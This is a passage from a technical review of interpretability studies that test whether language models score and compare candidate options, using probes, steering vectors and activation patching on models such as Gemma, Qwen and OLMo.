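The probe is more accurate in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, yet steering with it barely works. In a pilot with ten pairs and six layers, the largest swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering at up to 40 times the usual maximum strength produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17, which did not increase steadily with strength.

Good probes can make poor steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probe directions with the difference between two classes' average activations, the more usual choice for steering. Its formula and measured angles imply that, for the same side effects, probe directions should steer roughly a third to two thirds as strongly as that difference. This could explain part of the failure in Qwen but not a fifteenfold gap, and the same kind of probe steered Gemma very well.

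Gilg and colleagues point instead to Qwen's architecture. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and other research has found that steering along one direction works less well in such models. This is only a guess, since the evidence is ten pairs in one model. For now, the flip result holds for Gemma-3-27B and shouldn't be assumed for larger models.

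### Where the scores meet

Steering on the tasks' tokens affects which task Gemma chooses. Some later computation must use information from both tasks, but nobody has identified it in Gemma. An appendix narrows down where it could be.

The researchers ran each pair in both orders. They copied the activations at the last token of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying them in all layers at once reversed the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying them in a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed the choice more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, and stopped working at layer 35. So information about the choice seems to collect at this token after the layers where steering the tasks works best, and later computations seem to have read it by layer 35.

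In a smaller set of cases, the same transplant reversed the choice 84% of the time. Labeling the tasks with numbers instead of letters lowered this only to 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token stores both the position of the preferred task and its identity. The remaining 31% suggests a stored position, since the new prompt didn't contain the old tasks. Their claim about identity is harder to accept, because the two prompts list the tasks in opposite orders. A stored position and a stored identity would therefore favor different answers, so they can't both have contributed to the same reversal.

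The transplant also can't show whether the comparison has already happened. It would reverse the choice if the token held a finished decision, such as "the second task", but also if the token held two scores, one for each position, for a later layer to compare.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives an example of steering a decision rather than a score. Its prompts give a Qwen model two documents, and the experiment steers along a single axis that represents answering from the second document rather than the first. Steering at the end of the prompt changed the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7% in one direction and 32.2% in the other, while a random vector left it near 51%. Favouring one document on this axis means disfavouring the other, so the experiment can't separate the two candidates' scores. The preference vector can separate them because the researchers apply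 it to one task's tokens.

The missing part could resemble a mechanism that language models use to answer multiple-choice questions. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied why persuasive text makes models pick a wrong answer. In four model families, including Gemma-3, they traced much of the effect to a few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. A one-dimensional feature on the options' tokens controls where those heads attend, and changing it changes the answer. Such a head compares the options by dividing its attention between them.

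Gemma could choose between tasks in the same way, with the preference vector making a task attract more attention from the end of the message. Freezing the attention weights while steering one task would test this.

### Supplied and self-generated candidates

The prompt lists both tasks, so they are supplied candidates, unlike the self-generated "rabbit" and "habit," which the model produces from a line that contains neither word.

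Supplied candidates are easier to study because each has its own tokens and remains available however low its score falls. Candidates the model generates itself can share a token, as the two rhymes do at the line break, so a vector added there affects both. A self-generated candidate with a low score may also never become active.

In research on human decisions, *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* similarly distinguishes generating options from evaluating and selecting them, but proposes that people have already partly evaluated an option by the time it comes to mind. If language models work this way too, how strongly "rabbit" is activated would already reflect how well it fits, and there would be no separate score to steer. Gemma's ability to score tasks it has read is therefore only weak evidence that a model scores rhymes it has come up with itself.

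### The Value Axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B of how well the model's own work in progress is going. They built 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule and subtracted the average activations before the rule was satisfied from the average afterward. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

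On competition maths problems, readings along this axis were higher when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and they dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and backtracked. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high value made it backtrack less.

This score affects what the model does, but it applies only to what the model is currently doing. A network could follow a single plan with a fallback, continuing while the score is high and trying something else when it drops, without ever scoring the alternative.

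The study also includes a choice between rival words, which the value axis doesn't seem to determine. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word from a short list, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The copies then picked the right word 88% of the time. When the researchers placed each word in the model's reply in turn, the trained word had the highest reading on the value axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. So the training raised the word's value, but a model that picked the word with the highest reading would have been right much less often than the trained copies were.

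A comparison would need scores at the words in the user's list. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest reading there hardly changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%. In the untrained model, steering a listed word towards high value didn't make the model pick it more often either.

A second direction, the "boundary" axis, did better. The researchers built it by contrasting the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the next one, written after the first positive feedback. Steering a listed word along this axis raised the model's rate of picking that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. This is a small flip test on one supplied candidate, but it worked in the upward direction, where steering hardly changed Gemma's choices between harmless tasks. Jiang and colleagues interpret the boundary axis as a general sense of how good something is, and the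 value axis as the model's confidence in its own course.

### Hidden valence

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave a model a choice between two tasks but supplied the score themselves. They computed a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, by averaging a model's activations over short passages about states such as contentment and relief, then subtracting the average for passages about states such as dread and frustration.

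The candidates were two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model described each zone six times without any steering. The researchers then had it read the whole conversation again and added the valence vector only during the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone it would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that later tokens read by attention. They measured the effect with the choice margin

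$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U,$$

where $S$ is the steered zone and $U$ the other.

In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised this margin from 1.78 to 3.53. The odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1, although the model would have chosen that zone without steering. Across 160 conversations, the margin rose steadily with the dose, and random vectors had much smaller effects. Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect of this kind.

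Of all these experiments, this one most clearly leaves a candidate's content untouched, because the researchers changed the valence of one zone without changing the other zone or any of the words. The hidden mark also seems to belong to the zone rather than to the model's own state. In three models, the effect was 0.99 to 1.08 times as large when the visits were attributed to a person called Maya. The steering also shifted the models' predictions about what someone who had never visited either zone would choose.

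When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, positive steering made it less likely to name the steered zone, in every model that had shown the original effect. The effect therefore can't be a fixed push towards the zone's name, and the model must combine the mark with the question before it produces the name. Gilg and colleagues could similarly ask which task the model would rather avoid, to check whether their vector makes a task attractive or only makes it stand out.

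Still, the experiment doesn't show that models score rival candidates on their own. The zones had no value until the researchers added it by steering, and they steered only one zone in each conversation, so a model could pass by responding to that single mark without comparing the zones. The margin also doesn't show which zone's support changed. A better test would mark both zones with different amounts of valence and check whether the choice depended on the difference.

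Training seems to teach models to use valence more than to represent it. The valence vectors were almost identical at four stages of OLMo's training, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Their effect on choice was small in the base model and appeared mainly during DPO. A valence probe could therefore have worked equally well at every stage, even where valence hardly affected choice.

Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect, even though steering tasks works well in it. They always steered the middle layer, which in Gemma is layer 31, above the range where Gilg and colleagues found steering most effective. Berg and Kaiser also found that Gemma tended to avoid a steered zone whether the steering was positive or negative. Repeating the zone experiment at layer 23, once with the valence vector and once with the preference vector, would show whether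 the layer or the vector explains the different results.

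## Choosing numbers, actions and reasoning steps

When a user asks for a number between 1 and 30, there are exactly thirty correct answers, and a researcher can read the probability the model gives each one. Researchers can also list every option when an agent has four possible moves or a model has a handful of likely next tokens. This is harder with rhymes and diagnoses, because nobody knows how many other candidates the model may be representing. Several studies from late 2026 use countable choices, so they can show how changing one thing affects every alternative.

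### One neuron and thirty correct answers

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B and two related models to pick numbers. For the range 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B typically put 79% of the probability on 17. Huang and Liu then searched the later layers for single neurons that influence the choice and selected one in layer 29.

When the range was 1 to 40, setting this neuron to zero raised the share of sampled replies that were 17 from 0.02 to 0.77. Huang and Liu had selected the neuron using the same range, which makes a large effect more likely, but they measured the effect on 16 new wordings of the request. Setting any one of a hundred random neurons to zero raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.003.

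The neuron does not hold a fixed score that counts against 17. Zeroing it raised the odds of 17 relative to 15 in all twelve prompts with the range 1 to 40, but lowered them in all twelve with the range 1 to 30, typically by a factor of about 4.3 in each direction. The size of the edit and the text before the answer also differed between the ranges, but those differences should not reverse the effect of a fixed score.

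The researchers' fits suggest that the neuron acts on leading digits. The more negative its activation, the more it favours numbers that begin with 2 or 3 over numbers that begin with 1. In two prompts with the wider range, zeroing the neuron changed the model's answer from 23 to 17.

About 87% of the shift in support from "2" to "1" came from later MLPs, in layers 32 to 35, which responded to the edit. About 7% came from the neuron's own output. These percentages don't show whether those MLPs weigh one number against another or add to each digit's support separately.

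### Gaining on one rival and losing to another

Huang and Liu also made a much smaller edit, on the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Just before the answer, they raised the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04. The model's reply changed from 17 to 15.

| Number | Probability before | Probability after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 | 0.83 |
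| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 1.26 |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 | 0.55 |

The edit made 17 less likely, but it reduced the probability of 23 by a larger factor, so the odds of 17 against 23 rose by half. A researcher who tracked only that pair would conclude that the edit had promoted 17, although the model had stopped choosing it. Huang and Liu therefore distinguish an edit's effect on the odds between two candidates from its effect on which candidate the model chooses.

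They had predicted how editing this neuron would shift the odds of 17 against 23 on 18 prompts, and 34 of the 36 edits moved the odds as predicted and by more than a small threshold. But only one of the 199 conditions they measured, which included another neuron and several controls, changed the most likely number.

The exception was the prompt where the two numbers were closest. The edit lowered the log-odds of 17 against 15 on all 18 prompts, by 0.28 on average. On this prompt, 17 led by only 0.39 and the edit lowered the log-odds by 0.42. On the others, the gap was at least 3.0, too large for a shift of this size to reverse. Huang and Liu picked the exception because its answer had changed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such edits succeed. On a new wording where "7" led "5" by 10.9 after the shared "1", a slightly stronger edit moved the log-odds by 0.36 and the answer stayed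 at 17.

The margin control tests whether a flip depends on the lead, but independent votes pass it too. The edit also isn't a clean flip test, since it shifts the scores of all thirty numbers at once rather than the score of one.

### Following the edit past a shared digit

Qwen3-4B writes numbers one digit at a time, so 17 and 15 require different tokens only after the model has written "1". The next token is then "7" for 17 or "5" for 15.

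Huang and Liu switched off their edit before the model processed the "1". At that point the edited and unedited runs contained the same text, but the log-odds of "7" against "5" were +0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one. The difference had to come from the cache, which holds keys and values for each earlier token. The keys help determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the values are the information they receive from it.

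The researchers swapped parts of the cache between the two runs at the token just before the number. Swapping everything the edit had changed, in layers 30 to 35, reproduced the other run's answer exactly. Swapping only layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the difference. Within those two layers, swapping only the values accounted for about 54%, and swapping only the keys accounted for about 14%.

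These swaps also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Putting the edited state of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the log-odds from 0.390 to 0.104, and the answer stayed at 17. The reverse swap raised them from −0.030 to 0.257, which restored 17. Both swaps moved the log-odds by about 0.29, but only the second started close enough to zero to change the answer.

One attention head in layer 33 carried about 36% of the edit's total effect. Huang and Liu compared it with the other 31 heads in that layer. Replacing the output of either the single head or the other 31 directly raised the log-odds by about 0.02, but by the end of the network the single head's effect had grown to 0.153 and the others' to only 0.034. When they held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed, the gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025, so the late MLPs amplify the single head's signal far more than that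 of the other heads.

The MLPs could be where "7" and "5" compete, but the researchers tracked only the difference between the two logits, which doesn't show whether an MLP supports "7" or suppresses "5". On a second prompt, holding the MLPs fixed reversed which replacement had the larger effect, so their role depends on context.

The tracing shows that the model's state before the first digit influences the second digit. This doesn't require the model to represent 17 as a single number, and Huang and Liu don't claim that it does.

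### What the neuron does on ordinary prompts

Strong steering can push a feature to values that it never takes on real text. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), Che and Li propose a stricter check, which is to copy the feature's value from an input that shows a behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and then to copy in the other direction. They find that the two directions can give different results, so one successful copy isn't enough to tell whether the model relies on the feature.

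In a similar check, Huang and Liu copied their neuron's activation between ordinary requests for a number and requests to give every number an equal chance. In Qwen3-4B, this moved the output an average of 0.009 toward the other prompt's output, on a scale where 1 is a full match. In a related experiment with requests for a random number, copying the neuron alone gave −0.06, while copying the whole residual stream at layer 29 gave 0.42.

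The neuron can therefore redirect the choice even though it normally contributes little to differences between choices. Similarly, steering with Gemma's preference vector worked, but deleting the vector changed almost nothing.

### A suggestion in the reasoning text

An agent that reasons before it acts may favour several moves in turn. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning before each move, forced it to answer and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

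To test how firmly the model held its current choice, the researchers added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the runner-up was the correct move. They did this at different levels of confidence, defined as the current probability of the move the model eventually made. The results cover the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one eventually made.

| Confidence | Choice switched to the suggested move |
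|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect comes mostly from a sentence's content.

If the model compares moves, a larger lead should be harder to overturn, and the table fits that prediction. Confidence is only a rough measure of the lead, though. If the leading move has a probability of 0.6, the runner-up could have anything from 0.13 to 0.4. Confidence also rises as the reasoning goes on, and later suggestions worked less often. When Okcu and colleagues controlled for position, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18.

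Even if the suggestion's effect depended exactly on the size of the lead, that would not prove that the network compares moves. Suppose the suggestion adds 4 to the runner-up's logit and leaves every other logit alone. If the two leading moves have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the leader is ahead by 0.85 in log-odds. With 0.95 and 0.05 it is ahead by 2.94, and with 0.99 and 0.01 by 4.60. The suggestion would overturn the two smaller leads but not the largest, even though neither move's support depends on the other's.

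Editing the text also can't isolate one candidate's score, because the model processes the new sentence like any other part of its reasoning. The sentence could strengthen the runner-up, weaken the leader or make the model repeat the last move labelled correct. Naming the lowest-ranked move instead of the runner-up would help separate these possibilities. If the model only repeats the suggestion, it should choose both moves equally often, but if it compares scores, the lowest-ranked move should need a stronger suggestion.

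In another experiment, the group found that the forced answer depends heavily on the reasoning text. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

### Edits at a site that a probe can read

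Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by altering the network's activations at the last twelve or so reasoning tokens. A probe could predict the model's decisiveness from these activations. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with measured decisiveness, compared with 0.64 for a length-based baseline.

- Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size.
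- Replacing a small part of the activations with those from a decision that favoured another move never produced the other move.
- Replacing all the activations in this window changed the choice in 25.0% of cases, and in 20.8% it changed to the other decision's move.

The full replacement shows that the window contains some information about which move to make, since when the model's move changed, it usually changed to the intended one. The probe's accuracy was only a weak reason to expect the smaller edits to work, because the probe measures how strongly the model favours its leading move, which may not identify that move or show how good any of the four are. The model could also still attend to the rest of the reasoning, which was left unchanged.

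The researchers had no vector known to steer this model's moves, so they couldn't check whether their method would have detected such an effect. They conclude only that these edits don't reliably control the action, not that the model ignores the information.

### Values that the agent doesn't act on

The probe in the grid study measured decisiveness, whereas Luo, Pan and colleagues (*Represented but Not Used*, 2026) looked for the values of individual actions. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and gpt-oss-20b in a simulated online shop and in a 5×5 grid with obstacles that the agent discovers as it moves.

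In the grid, a move's value depended on how far the agent would still be from the goal, given the obstacles it had seen. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt ranked the moves well, even where an obstacle forced a detour and the straight-line distance gave the wrong answer. In 34% to 58% of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of the states.

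This is relevant to the score test because an obstacle further along can change the value of moving up without changing the move itself. However, the result is weaker than it looks because the probe may do part of the evaluation. The researchers trained it on correct distances, and the map of known obstacles is also easy to decode from the same activations. In the shop, their probe takes as input the difference between the activations for two products, so the probe itself does the subtraction.

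Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A different vector worked better, especially in later layers. For the grid, Luo and colleagues learned this vector from how activations change when the prompt marks a square as blocked instead of free. Steering with it during play changed 16.5% to 55.1% of decisions across both environments, and raised the smaller Qwen model's success in the grid from 14% to 30%.

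But each edit strengthened one action and weakened another in the same step, so these edits have the same limitation as the paired steering in Gemma. The probe's output also determined which action to favour, so the better play partly reflects that output.

### When the probe makes the choice

In the next study, the probe takes over the selection completely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, asked whether a reasoning model represents how its next word will affect its chance of solving a maths problem. They took points where Qwen3-1.7B was unusually uncertain and listed every next token with a probability of at least 1%. For each of these candidates, they let the model finish the problem 128 times and recorded the share of correct answers, $v(x,t)$, where $x$ is the text so far and $t$ the candidate. They then compared each candidate with the average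 of the set $C(x)$ at the same point:

$$\Delta v(x,t) = v(x,t) - \frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{t' \in C(x)} v(x,t').$$

The choice of a single token often mattered. The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average.

To predict these values, the researchers appended each candidate to the text in turn and trained linear probes on the activations at that token. On pairs whose values differed by at least eight points, the best probe reached a ranking score of 58.7%, where 50% is chance. The model's own probabilities for the same candidates scored 50.9%. The activations therefore contain a weak signal about the values, but the model's probabilities at these uncertain points hardly reflect it.

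Yang and colleagues then used a probe to choose among the candidates, testing it on 100 problems they had not used to train the probe. The model wrote its first 4,000 tokens normally. At up to 64 uncertain points in the next 4,000 tokens, the probe scored the candidates and they appended the one with the highest score. The model then finished on its own. Its accuracy rose from 50.21% to 54.51%, a gain of 4.30 points (95% interval 0.60 to 8.28).

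This intervention improves the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model compares the candidates. Normally, the model samples its next token from its own probabilities. In the experiment, the next token was

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in C(x)} g(x,t),$$

where $g$ is the probe's score. The step that compares the scores and picks the largest is part of the researchers' program, outside the network. An examiner who read each candidate and chose the most promising one could also raise the model's accuracy, and nobody would take that as evidence about how the model chooses.

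The experiment appends each candidate in a separate run, and the probe then reads that candidate's activations. The candidates are therefore never active together as competing options in one computation. The model also can't select a token using activations that arise only after that token is in place.

An appendix comes closer to the moment of choice. There, the researchers multiplied the activations from before the candidate by the vector that the model uses to compute the candidate's logit, one dimension at a time. A probe on these products reached 59.2%. The model's final logit is a sum of products of the same kind,

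$$z_t = \sum_d h_d\,u_{t,d},$$

where $h$ is the final activation after normalisation and $u_t$ is the token's output vector. The probe selects and reweights such products to predict value. So some information about the candidates' values is available before the model chooses, even though its output barely reflects it. To test whether the model can use this information, a researcher would have to raise one candidate's decoded value inside the network and check whether the model's own probability for that candidate rises.

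The probe may also have contributed less to the accuracy gain than the headline figure suggests. Choosing at random from the same candidates gave 51.84% accuracy. The probe scored 2.67 points higher, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.75 to 6.22, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the probe chose better than chance.

### How the studies relate to the three tests

Huang and Liu's edits are relevant to the flip test because they changed the winner in a close contest, but they altered support for all thirty numbers together. The suggestions by Okcu and colleagues are also relevant to the flip test, though they made the change in the text. Their activation edits, which were meant to do the same inside the network, mostly failed. Luo and colleagues' probes are relevant to the score test, and their steering is relevant to the flip test, although it changed both candidates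 at once. Yang and colleagues provide evidence only for the part of the score test that checks whether information about value is present.

None of these studies included an inhibition test. The number task would suit such a test well because a researcher could weaken the support for "7" after the shared "1" and measure the support for "5" in later layers, before the softmax.
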